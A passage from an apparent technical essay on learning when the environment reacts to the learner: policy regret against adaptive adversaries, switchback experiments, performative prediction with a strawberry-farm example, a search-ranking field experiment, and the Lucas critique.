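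In both cases, the seller gets better answers because it behaves more like a seller with a fixed price. A buyer has no reason to refuse a price of 6 that will never change. The buyer refused because of the seller's rule for learning, so an experiment with that rule could not show how the buyer would respond to a permanent price.

Misleading a learner is harder when the deceiver's losses are the learner's gains. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers a learner that plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who foresees its decisions but not its random draws. The opponent could lose on purpose whenever the learner tries always playing rock, hoping to exploit it later. But the learner can choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, this strategy averages 0 whatever the opponent does, so the opponent cannot make it look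 worse than it is. Demski sketches a possible proof that the learner will do at least this well in the long run. In the sketch, either the opponent keeps losing on purpose and the learner profits, or the deception stops and the learner comes to prefer the random strategy. The seller has no such protection, because the buyer can refuse any price above zero. When the buyer refuses a price of 6, the buyer gives up a gain of only 2, while the seller loses a sale worth 6.

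## Learning against an adversary that reacts to past actions

In bandit theory, a learner plays T rounds. In round t it takes an action Xₜ and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. It sees this loss but not the losses that other actions would have produced. Whatever determines the losses is called the *adversary*. The adversary can be a party that reacts to the learner, and it need not be hostile. Examples include a buyer who misleads a seller on purpose, customers who adapt to a model that a company has deployed, and the drivers around a self-driving car.

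An *oblivious adversary* fixes the loss of every action in every round before play begins. An *adaptive adversary* can make the loss in round t depend on all the learner's actions so far. We write fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss in round t after actions x₁ to xₜ. An adaptive adversary may know the learner's algorithm, but it cannot foresee random draws. It therefore resembles the predictor that extrapolates from past actions.

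### Two kinds of regret

Researchers usually judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much more it lost than it would have lost by always taking the best single action y. Against an adaptive adversary, we can calculate this in two ways:

Regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

Policy regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Most work uses the first formula, ordinary regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that it compares the learner with someone who plays y in every round while the adversary keeps reacting to the learner's original actions, which nobody could actually do. They therefore propose policy regret, in which the adversary reacts to y as well. Policy regret measures a policy effect, whereas ordinary regret adds up act effects, since it changes one action at a time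 and leaves the adversary's response as it was.

Minimizing ordinary regret and minimizing policy regret can conflict completely. Suppose the predictor in the two-box bandit fills the closed box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round, and the agent one-boxes in N of T rounds. Ignoring the first round, it earns 10N from the closed box and 5(T − N) from the open one. If it had secretly two-boxed in every round, it would have found the same boxes and earned 10N + 5T, so its ordinary regret is 5N. If it had really one-boxed in every round, it would have earned 10T, so its policy regret is 5(T − N). The two regrets always add up to 5T. An agent that always two-boxes has no ordinary regret and the highest possible policy regret, and the reverse is true of an agent that always one-boxes. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that such conflicts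 also occur with adversaries that have longer memories.

A learner can even achieve low regret by making every alternative look bad. Suppose that after one particular action, the adversary sets the next round's loss to 1 whatever the learner does. A learner that repeats this action loses 1 in nearly every round, but its regret stays close to zero because any other action would have lost just as much in those rounds with the adversary's losses held fixed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari write that the algorithm "certainly isn't learning how to choose good actions".

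### An adversary that never forgives

We want a learner's policy regret to grow more slowly than T, so that its average per round approaches zero. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee this against every adaptive adversary.

Any learner plays some action y in the first round with a probability p above zero. The adversary sets the first loss to 0. If the first action was y, it sets every later loss to 1 for all actions, and otherwise to 0. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while always playing any one action other than y gives a loss of 0. The learner's policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which grows linearly with T. For example, a learner that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin has an expected loss of 499.5 over 1,000 rounds. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, since all actions have the same loss in any given round.

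Exploration cannot help here, because by the time the learner first sees a loss of 1, it can no longer change its first action, and no later action will show what would have happened if it had started differently. A learner that never starts with y is safe from this adversary, but another adversary could punish the action it does start with. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every adversary, but it does not determine how well a learner can do against a particular one.

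### An adversary that copies the learner

Arora, Dekel and Tewari also describe an adversary designed to defeat EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm. EXP3 gives each action a probability and lowers it when the action leads to a loss. EXP3 receives only the loss of the action it took, so it divides that loss by the probability it had given the action, much like the importance weighting of old data. It then makes each action's probability proportional to exp(−η · L), where L is the sum of the action's adjusted losses and η is a small learning rate.

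The adversary knows every past action and loss, so it can repeat this calculation and find EXP3's current probabilities. It then sets each action's loss equal to its probability. If EXP3 plays the first of two actions with probability 0.7, the losses are 0.7 and 0.3, and its expected loss is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The action that EXP3 plays more often has the higher loss, so the algorithm shifts towards the other until both have a probability of about one half. Its expected loss is lowest there, at 0.5 a round, so its expected total loss over 10,000 rounds is at least 5,000.

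An agent that always plays the first action does far better. The adversary applies EXP3's calculation to this agent's record too. In every round, the loss equals the calculated probability, so dividing one by the other gives exactly 1. After n rounds the first action's adjusted losses add up to n, while the other action has none, and the calculated probability of the first action is

1 / (1 + e^(ηn))

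With η = 0.0083, a typical value for 10,000 rounds, this falls from 0.5 to 0.30 after 100 rounds and to 0.016 after 500. The agent's total loss is only about 84.

The agent does well because the adversary is predicting EXP3, not the agent. Similarly, Death might wait in Aleppo because anyone using EXP3 would have left Damascus by now, while the agent stays there. If the adversary found out that the agent always plays the same action, it could set that action's loss to 1. Policy regret does not include this further reaction, because it accounts for the adversary's responses to different actions but assumes that its rule for responding stays the same.

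### Repeating each action in blocks

Learning becomes possible if the adversary's memory is limited. Suppose each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to adapt any ordinary bandit algorithm to this case. The algorithm picks an action, and the learner repeats it for a block of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m. The algorithm then receives the block's average loss as if it were the loss from a single round.

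This works because playing y for one block has almost the same effect on that block's losses as always playing y. In the first m rounds of a block where the learner secretly plays y, the adversary still remembers some of the learner's earlier actions, so the loss in each round can differ by at most 1 from what it would be if the learner had always played y. In the other τ − m rounds, the adversary remembers only y, so the losses are identical.

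If the original algorithm guarantees a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, then

policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks, each of which counts for τ rounds. The second allows for the m unrepresentative rounds in each block, and the third for an incomplete block at the end. With two actions, EXP3 guarantees a regret of about 3.12√J. For a million rounds and an adversary that remembers 10 actions, we get:

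| Block length, τ | Regret over blocks | Cost of the adversary's memory | Bound on policy regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 21,400 | 212,800 | 234,200 | 0.23 |
| 345 | 57,900 | 29,000 | 87,200 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 139,300 | 5,000 | 146,300 | 0.15 |

In short blocks, the adversary spends too many rounds still reacting to actions from earlier blocks, while long blocks give the algorithm too few chances to learn. For a million rounds, Arora, Dekel and Tewari suggest blocks of 47 rounds if the learner does not know m, the number of past actions the adversary reacts to. A learner that knows m is 10 can do better with blocks of about 345 rounds. The best block length grows in proportion to T^(1/3), where T is the number of rounds, and the bound on policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3). With eight times as many rounds, blocks should therefore be twice as long, and the bound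 per round is half as large. EXP3's regret bound against an oblivious adversary, which does not react to the learner's actions, grows like √T and is only about 3,100 for a million rounds.

A learner that knows m can also exclude the first m rounds of each block from the average. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing in the last hundred rounds, and the agent uses blocks of 1,000 rounds. One-boxing then averages 9.5 in a block that follows two-boxing, and two-boxing averages 5.5 in a block that follows one-boxing. Excluding the first hundred rounds of each block makes the averages exactly 10 and 5, the values of the two policies.

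The guarantee only compares the learner with an agent that always takes the same action. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever at least 95 of the last 100 actions were one-boxing. Then two-boxing in every twentieth round earns slightly more than always one-boxing, but the learner will find this out only if it tries that pattern as one of its options.

### The cost of switching

Arora, Dekel and Tewari did not know whether another method could beat T^(2/3). In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved that no method can beat it by more than a logarithmic factor. Their adversary fixes the basic losses in advance and charges the learner an extra 1 whenever the learner changes its action, so the adversary needs to remember only the learner's previous action.

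In this construction, one action is always slightly better than the others, but all the losses also rise and fall together at random. When the learner sees a low loss, it cannot tell whether it has found the best action or all the losses have fallen. It can learn which action is better only by switching actions and comparing the losses before and after the switch.

If the level were independent in every round, the learner could play each action for a long time and compare the averages, which takes only one switch for two actions. If each level were the previous one plus a random step, the losses would eventually leave the range from 0 to 1. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) allowed losses outside this range in an earlier proof. Dekel and colleagues instead add the random step to the level of an earlier round. They choose that round by writing the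 current round's number in binary and changing its last 1 to 0. For example, the level in round 180 (10110100) builds on the level in round 176 (10110000). Each level is then the sum of only a few steps, which limits how far it drifts, but a learner that keeps playing the same action still learns very little.

The gap between the actions is set to roughly T^(−1/3), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap is 0.01 for a million rounds, and the learner needs about 10,000 switches to identify the better action. Making those switches adds about 10,000 to its loss. If it makes far fewer, it plays a worse action much of the time, which also adds a loss on the order of 10,000. A learner that could see the losses of all actions in every round could compare them without switching, and its regret would grow only like √T.

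Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, has since found the exact rate, (T/log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of actions. Simple blocks are slightly suboptimal. Gan's learner changes its action up to four times at random moments within a block, and gives more weight to losses close to a change, when the common level has had little time to drift. This works because the switching cost is added separately and doesn't distort the losses. If the adversary takes many rounds to adjust, the losses just after a change are the least reliable, and the learner should ignore them.

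### Switchback experiments

Companies use blocks for the same reason when they compare two treatments in a switchback experiment. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* assumes that a treatment can affect outcomes for at most m further periods, which is the same condition as an m-round memory. To estimate the effect of using one treatment permanently instead of the other, the analysis uses a period only if it and the m periods before it all had the same treatment.

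The best design in the paper draws a new treatment every m periods, except that the first and last blocks are twice as long. Two successive blocks receive the same treatment half the time, so about half the periods are usable. Drawing more often would make long runs of one treatment rarer, and drawing less often would leave fewer independent comparisons. If the effects of a price change last two hours, a ride-hailing company should draw a new treatment every two hours, whether it records outcomes hourly or half-hourly.

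*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* gives an example in which a company tests fares of $2 and $2.20 a mile on 20,000 ride requests, in 20 blocks of 1,000. A fare also affects where drivers are afterwards, which might influence the next 200 requests. Leaving out the first 200 requests of each block keeps 16,000 of them, but the company still has only 20 independent draws of the fare. The paper also tests how long such effects last. It first assumes a short duration, then tries longer ones until the test no longer rejects the assumption. The result is a minimum, because the test may miss weak effects that last longer.

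*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) calculates how much it helps to leave out the start of each block when the effects of past treatments fade at a steady percentage rate. In a standard switchback experiment of length T, the error shrinks like T^(−1/3), so reducing it to a tenth takes an experiment a thousand times as long. If the analyst leaves out suitable periods, the error shrinks almost like T^(−1/2), so the experiment needs to be only about a hundred times as long.

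These methods work better for prices than for reputations. If drivers in a city took three months to get used to a new style of driving, a car company might need six-month blocks and would complete only ten in five years. Long blocks also do not help when people know the experiment will end and wait until it does.

### Opponents who are learning too

An opponent in a repeated game usually tries to do well for itself rather than to maximize the learner's regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that the conflict between ordinary regret and policy regret can then disappear. They call an algorithm *stable* if changing the opponent's last few actions hardly changes what the algorithm does next, and they prove that EXP3 is stable. If both players use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret, both also have low policy regret.

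However, this version of policy regret replaces only the player's last m actions with the alternative. An opponent that learns slowly will barely react to such a brief change, though it might react strongly to a permanent one. For example, a seller that uses a stable algorithm may keep its price the same after ten refusals in a row but cut it after a thousand.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) also object in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that this result limits how much opponents can adapt and compares the learner only with fixed actions. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who minimize ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. If both play *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, they earn 0.6 each. Yet tit-for-tat has high ordinary regret, because regret is calculated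 as if the other player would have kept cooperating, and defecting would then have earned more.

Liu and colleagues therefore compare the learner with strategies that can respond to the history of the game, and take into account how opponents would have reacted to those strategies. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have low regret. No learner can keep this regret low against every opponent, so Liu and colleagues require players to behave similarly after similar histories. They also note that an early action can influence play long after every player has forgotten it. Two tit-for-tat players each remember only one round, but if one defects once by mistake, they will take turns defecting forever.

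Learning is harder still when the situation changes during the game. In a *Markov game*, each episode has several steps, and both players' actions affect which situation comes next. With 2 actions, 10 situations and 10 steps, a player has 2¹⁰⁰ policies that specify one action for each situation and step. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that even an opponent with a short memory and a fixed rule can make learning infeasible, by responding to each policy in a way that is unrelated to its responses to the others. The learner would then have to try nearly every policy.

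They therefore assume a *consistent* opponent, whose behaviour in a given situation and step depends only on what the learner's recent policies do there. If the opponent remembers only the current policy, the learner has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 responses to learn. If it remembers m policies, the learner plays a policy for m − 1 episodes before recording data. Policy regret then grows only as √T. This doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) result, because here neither the game nor the opponent's rule changes over time, so the learner can compare policies from a few long runs and rarely needs to switch.

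Consistency may not hold on the road, since drivers who have seen a car give way at roundabouts may expect it to do the same at junctions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) instead assumes that small changes in the learner's apparent behaviour cause only small changes in the opponent's response. The learner keeps each policy for a long stretch but drops it early if the data contradict the model used to choose it. Its policy regret again grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. The approach also works for opponents whose memory fades gradually but never ends. It does not cover a predictor that fills the box only for agents that one-box at least 95% of the time, because a tiny change in policy can then leave the box empty.

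### Mistakes that the learner can repair

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) call an environment *recoverable* if the agent can still reach the best possible long-run average reward, whatever it has done so far. They do not require the environment to forget the agent's past actions. The adversary that punishes a first move forever is not recoverable.

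They prove that for any list of recoverable environments, even an infinite one, some learner comes as close as desired to the best average again and again in every environment on the list. Between those times, its average may fall far. To stay near the best average, the learner needs an environment where it can recover quickly enough that the lasting loss from k mistakes becomes small compared with k as k grows.

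One of their examples shows why speed matters. Action A always pays 1. In one possible world, action B never pays anything. In the others, B pays 2 once the agent's longest run of B exceeds the total number of times it has taken A, provided that it has taken A at least s times, where s differs from world to world. After 1,000 rounds of A, the agent needs more than 1,000 consecutive rounds of B to find out whether B pays. If B doesn't pay, the test cuts the agent's average reward to about a half. A single test can't rule out that B will pay later, because s may be larger than the number of times the agent has taken A so far. An agent that keeps testing does badly in the world where B never pays, and an agent that stops does badly in some other world.

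An agent whose reputation depends on its whole record has a similar problem. Suppose the probability that the predictor fills the box equals the share of past rounds in which the agent one-boxed, and the agent has two-boxed 1,000 times. If it one-boxes for the next 1,000 rounds, it will earn about 3,070 over those rounds, compared with 5,000 if it keeps two-boxing. An agent that had one-boxed from the start would earn 10,000 over the same rounds.

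## Predictions and policies that change the population they are applied to

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation service that sends everyone down an empty road soon fills it with cars. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. The paper studies what happens when a company keeps updating its model with data that the model has shaped.

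They write θ for the settings of a model, such as the weight a credit score gives to each fact about an applicant. The *distribution map* D gives, for each θ, the distribution of data D(θ) that the company will see once the model is in use and people have responded to it. Choosing θ therefore amounts to choosing a policy, and the borrowers or drivers play the part of the predictor. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on the data that another model φ produces. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

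PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if, once it is deployed, no other model would do better on the resulting data.

### A farm that keeps adjusting its output

Suppose a farm takes θ crates of strawberries to market every week, at a cost of θ²/2. Buyers decide what to offer before the farm arrives, and they offer less if they expect more crates. Once they are used to θ crates, the price per crate, z, averages 12 − θ/2. The farm wants to maximize its earnings, θz − θ²/2.

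The farm could look at recent prices and choose the output that would have earned the most. If the price averaged 9, this is 9 crates, because 9θ − θ²/2 is highest at θ = 9. Buyers then get used to the new output, the price changes, and the farm adjusts again. Companies do much the same when they retrain a model on new data. A farm that starts with 6 crates goes through these steps:

| Crates, θ | Average price, 12 − θ/2 | Earnings, 12θ − θ² | Output that looks best at this price |
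|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 36 | 9 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 27 | 7.5 |
| 7.5 | 8.25 | 33.75 | 8.25 |
| 8.25 | 7.875 | 30.94 | 7.875 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 8 |

The farm settles at the stable point of 8 crates and earns 32 a week. The optimal choice was the 6 crates it started with, which earned 36. The farm switched from 6 crates because, at a price of 9, it seemed that 9 crates would earn 40.5.

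If a farm that usually brings 8 crates brings 6 one week without warning, the price stays at 8 and the farm earns 30, so the act effect is −2. If it always brings 6, the price rises to 9 and the farm earns another 6, so the policy effect is −2 + 6 = +4. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, split the effect of every change of model into the same two parts. They call the first *learning*, which is doing well on the data as they are, and the second *steering*, which is moving the data to where the model does better.

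When a model can steer outcomes, the optimal model can predict rates that don't match the true ones. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, predictions are partly self-fulfilling. With one choice of numbers, 75% of a high-risk group default if the model predicts 75%, and 25% of an equally large low-risk group default if it predicts 25%. This model is stable and predicts both rates exactly. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, and the true rates become about 77% and 23%. It is wrong about both rates, but its average squared error is 0.1833 instead of 0.1875, because its predictions make the outcomes more certain and so easier to predict. "Optimal" here means best for whoever's loss is being measured, and the extra defaults in the high-risk group do not count against the model.

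A company can check whether its model is stable by retraining it on the data it already has and seeing whether it changes. This test doesn't show whether the model is optimal, because that depends on the data other models would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

### When retraining converges

As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because an influential forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. For the farm, that forecast is 8, since an output of 8 leads to a price of 8. But their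 result does not show that a forecaster who repeatedly corrects the last forecast will reach such a forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which repeated retraining does reach a stable point:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when θ changes by one unit. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum, and γ measures how sharply. β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes by one unit.

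If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, and the best models for those two sets of data are at most (β/γ)εd apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero, and there is only one stable point.

For the farm, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 1/2, so the gap between its output and 8 crates halves in every round. If the price fell by 1 for each crate instead of 1/2, a farm that started at 4 crates would alternate between 4 and 8 forever, although 6 would be stable. If the price fell by more than 1 for each crate, the swings would grow until the farm ran out of land or customers.

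Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions does not hold. There may not even be a stable point. Suppose a forecaster publishes a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the number is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A forecaster who always publishes the last outcome as the next forecast will alternate between 1 and 0. The forecast with the smallest squared error is 1/2, but the outcome would then be 0, so the forecaster would switch to 0.

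They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if people respond weakly. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data shift by one unit. This bound is useful when ε is tiny but may be uninformative otherwise. For a farm that can bring at most 12 crates, L is 12, and the theorem guarantees only that the two outputs are within 12 crates of each other, which already follows from the farm's limit. The actual distance is 2 crates, and it costs the farm a ninth of what it could earn.

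### Stable models and ratifiable policies

A stable model resembles a ratifiable policy. In both cases, the agent has no reason to change its current policy if it takes everyone's response to that policy as given. Like a ratifiable policy, a stable model exists if others' responses are continuous and some further conditions hold. These further conditions are met if the loss is convex and continuous and the possible settings form a closed and bounded range.

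The parallel is weaker for randomizing. In Death in Damascus, tossing a coin is ratifiable if Death knows only the odds. Randomizing does not help a forecaster with no stable point, because the outcome responds to the number the forecaster publishes, just as a coin does not help against a Death who foresees how it lands.

The guarantee of closeness does not hold for the two-box bandit either. If the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p and the agent one-boxes with probability p′, the agent earns 5 + 10p − 5p′. This is linear in p′, so γ is zero and the theorem does not apply. Retraining goes directly to always two-boxing, which is as far as possible from the optimal policy.

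Stability describes where retraining stops, and it is useful in practice because the company no longer has to keep changing its model. Unlike ratifiability, it is not meant as a test of rational choice.

### Learning how the population responds

To find the optimal model, a company has to learn about the distribution map by deploying different models. It could treat each model as an action in a bandit and record only the resulting loss. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that this wastes information. After deploying θ, the company sees a whole sample of data from D(θ). Because it knows its own loss formula, it can calculate how any other model θ′ would have done on the same data. The only thing it does not know is how the data would change if it deployed θ′. If it knows ε, it can limit that uncertainty:

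|PR(θ′) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))| ≤ Lε · |θ′ − θ|

Suppose the farm can bring at most 12 crates and knows that the average price never changes by more than 0.5 per crate. It brings 8 crates for a while, sees an average price of 8 and earns 32. If it brought 2 crates instead, the average price would be between 5 and 11, so it would earn between 8 and 20. The farm can therefore rule out 2 crates without trying it, and the same calculation rules out every output below 4. If it then tries 12 crates, it sees a price of 6 and earns nothing, but it can also rule out every output above 8. The best choice must therefore be between 4 and 8 crates. A farm that looked only at its earnings, and knew that they change by at most 12 per crate, could use the same two trials to rule out only outputs above about 9.3.

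The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues works in phases. It tries models spread over the range that remains, drops the parts that cannot contain the best model, and then repeats this with finer spacing and longer trials. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the complexity of the models, its regret after T deployments grows at most like

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

The number d reflects how many nearly optimal models there are, and is at most the number of settings in θ. The regret depends on ε, which measures how strongly people respond, but not on how erratically the loss varies from one model to the next. If nobody responds, ε is zero and only the √T term remains, because a single deployment then shows how every model would do, apart from sampling error. Even then, the usual bandit bound for this problem would get worse as d increased.

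But the company has to know ε in advance, and it may rule out the best model if it assumes too small a value. No value is large enough for a predictor that responds abruptly, such as one that fills the closed box only for agents that one-box at least 95% of the time.

Knowing the form of the response helps more. If the farm knew that the price follows a straight line, it could work out from the prices at 8 and 12 crates that 6 is best. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that with linear shifts of this kind, regret grows only like √T, even if the performative risk is irregular.

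*Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) argues that we should count the people who are subject to inferior models during the search, not just the number of deployments. Its method first chooses which data distribution to aim for, then learns which model would bring it about. The risk can be convex in the distribution even when it is not convex in θ, which makes it much easier to minimize. The total regret over N people grows roughly like N^(5/6), so halving the guaranteed limit on average harm per person takes about 64 times as many people.

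### Who adapts faster

All of this assumes that people have adapted to a model before the company replaces it. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) instead let both the company and the people learn over time and find that the outcome depends on which side adapts faster.

If the company updates its model rarely, people have time to find their best response to each version. The company can then compare models by how well they do after people have adapted. Zrnic and colleagues prove that it can approach the performative optimum this way if the performative risk is convex. In their proof, the company also varies its model slightly at random and observes the loss after people have responded. Updating slowly is not enough by itself, since a farm that waits for prices to settle before each adjustment, but takes those prices as given,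 still ends up at 8 crates.

If the company updates much faster than people do, the roles are reversed. Suppose a spam filter retrains every few hours, while spammers change their emails once a week. The spammers then need to know how the filter will react to an email, and it matters little how well the email gets past the current filter. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who used such a reaction by logging off together, waiting until the pricing algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares, and then logging back on.

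Both sides can be better off if the population leads. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' models, which we can read as a lender and its applicants, applicants can inflate a score by up to a fixed amount, say 2 points. If the lender leads, every applicant inflates by 2 points, so the lender gives the score a weight of only 0.2, and each applicant gains 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 in predicted creditworthiness. If the applicants lead, they consider that the lender will trust the score less if they inflate it more. The lender's best weight after an inflation of μ is 1/(1 + μ²), so the applicants gain μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest at μ = 1. They therefore inflate by 1 point, the lender gives the score a weight of 0.5, and each applicant gains 0.5. The lender's loss due to inflation falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

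We should not expect real applicants to hold back like this. In the model, they choose a single μ as a group, but one real applicant among thousands has no influence on the lender's weight. With a weight of 0.5, an applicant who inflates by 2 points instead of 1 gains 1 instead of 0.5. If everyone does so, the weight falls and they each gain only 0.4. The act effect for each applicant therefore has the opposite sign from the policy effect for the group. The lender in this example also cannot subtract a constant from everyone's score, which would cancel uniform inflation. Zrnic and colleagues found the same preference for letting the population lead when they simulated a different model, in which only people with bad outcomes inflate their scores.

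### Populations that respond with delay

The distribution map does not specify how long people take to respond. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that traffic may settle within hours of a change in recommended routes, while borrowers may take years to learn what a new lending model rewards. A company that has to wait for real people to respond after each change may take impractically long to find a good model, and Kehrenberg and colleagues "know of no solution to this problem".

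Researchers describe gradual adaptation with a *transition map*, which makes the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model. In a simple version, a share λ of the population stays as it was in each period, and the rest responds to the current model θ:

next distribution = λ · current distribution + (1 − λ) · D(θ)

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the farm switches from 8 crates to 6. In the first week the average price rises from 8 to 8.1, and the farm earns 30.6, which is 1.4 less than before. If the farm stopped there, it would have measured an effect close to the act effect of −2. Its weekly earnings exceed the old 32 from the fourth week, and by the end of the eighth week it has made up its early losses. Repeated retraining can also converge under conditions on the transition map, but for this farm it would again lead to 8 crates, more slowly.

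Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population's data change across a range of deployed models. Such a dataset would cover only the models somebody had tried, and collecting it could be very expensive or unethical. Researchers usually take an ordinary dataset, such as credit records, and add an invented rule for how people respond. They can then check whether an algorithm works under that rule, but not whether people follow it. Under many of these rules, people can react to a model's exact settings, although real borrowers usually see only its decisions.

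Real data are easier to obtain when a prediction changes the outcome but not the facts it is based on. For example, some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. The help may change whether a student graduates, but not the student's past grades. The positivity problem remains, however, because a single model always gives the same prediction for the same kind of student. Its data therefore generally do not show how a different prediction would have affected those students.

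### How search rankings steer clicks

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports a field experiment on how strongly a search engine company's choices can steer people. In 2017, the European Commission had fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results and demoting its rivals. The experiment measured how many clicks such a change redirects. The researchers could not alter Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it.

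Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers used the extension for their everyday searches. For each new search, it chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes, sometimes also swapping the first two results. The setup took about 40 milliseconds, and in a test round users gave no sign of noticing the changes. The researchers recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after they removed each person's first four days and the pages that the extension could not read reliably. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

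The result that Google ranked first received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when it swapped places with the second, a loss of 44%. It lost more than half its clicks when it moved down two places. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, moving the result down one place and showing the usual advertisements and boxes reduced its clicks by 66%, compared with leaving it first on a page without them. In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Anyone who judged relevance by clicks alone would therefore find support for almost any order, which is why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. Google's own order was still informative, since its first choice got more clicks at the top than the other results did there.

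*Performative Power* (2022) cites an earlier study of ads that estimated a smaller effect. Moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, an increase of about 21%.

The browser experiment measured an act effect. The volunteers had learned from years of using Google that the first result is usually good, and an occasional swap they did not notice would hardly change that belief. The analysis depends on this, because it assumes that how results are arranged in one search does not affect behaviour in another. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small for this reason, and report that an experiment on Bing in the Commission's case had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

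But the Commission's case was about a lasting change in the ranking. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a comparison site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks among the top two results. They multiply these shares by a slightly reduced version of the 66% and conclude that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. This assumes that a permanent demotion would have the same effect as a long series of unnoticed ones. The loss would be smaller if users learned that Google's first result had become less useful, because some would look further down the page or go directly to the site. It could also grow, since users who never noticed the change might forget the site.

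## Recovering a policy's effect from small deviations

The browser experiment could not show how a lasting change in Google's ranking would affect people's trust in it. In some other settings, economists have found ways to work out such responses from small changes, without adopting the new policy.

Suppose a policy depends on a number p, such as the probability of one-boxing. Its value is V = Σ π(a) R(a,π), and p affects both factors. By the product rule,

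dV/dp = Σ (dπ(a)/dp) · R(a,π) + Σ π(a) · (dR(a,π)/dp)

The first sum, the *direct term*, measures what the agent gains by taking some actions more often while others respond as before. The second sum, the *response term*, measures what the agent gains because others respond differently. In the two-box bandit, the direct term is −5 (the loss from the open box) and the response term is 10 (the gain from a fuller closed box), so the slope of V is 5.

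Ordinary exploration varies the agent's actions under one policy, so it estimates only the direct term, and so does importance weighting. An agent could estimate the whole slope by changing p slightly and letting the predictor respond, but a small gain is hard to detect. At p = 0.5, the reward has a standard deviation of about 5.6, while raising p to 0.51 increases the average reward by 0.05 a round. To measure that gain with a standard error of half its size, the agent would need about 100,000 rounds at each probability. For a change from 0.5 to 0.6, about 1,000 rounds at each would be enough.

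### The Lucas critique

A central bank influences spending and prices by setting an interest rate. Households and firms care about future rates as well as today's, so their decisions depend on how they expect the bank to behave. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that relationships estimated from past data cannot be used to predict a new policy's effects, because people formed their habits under the old one. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*. Lucas observed that a change in policy alters both how the policy variables behave, which corresponds to the direct term, and how people respond to them, which corresponds to the response term.

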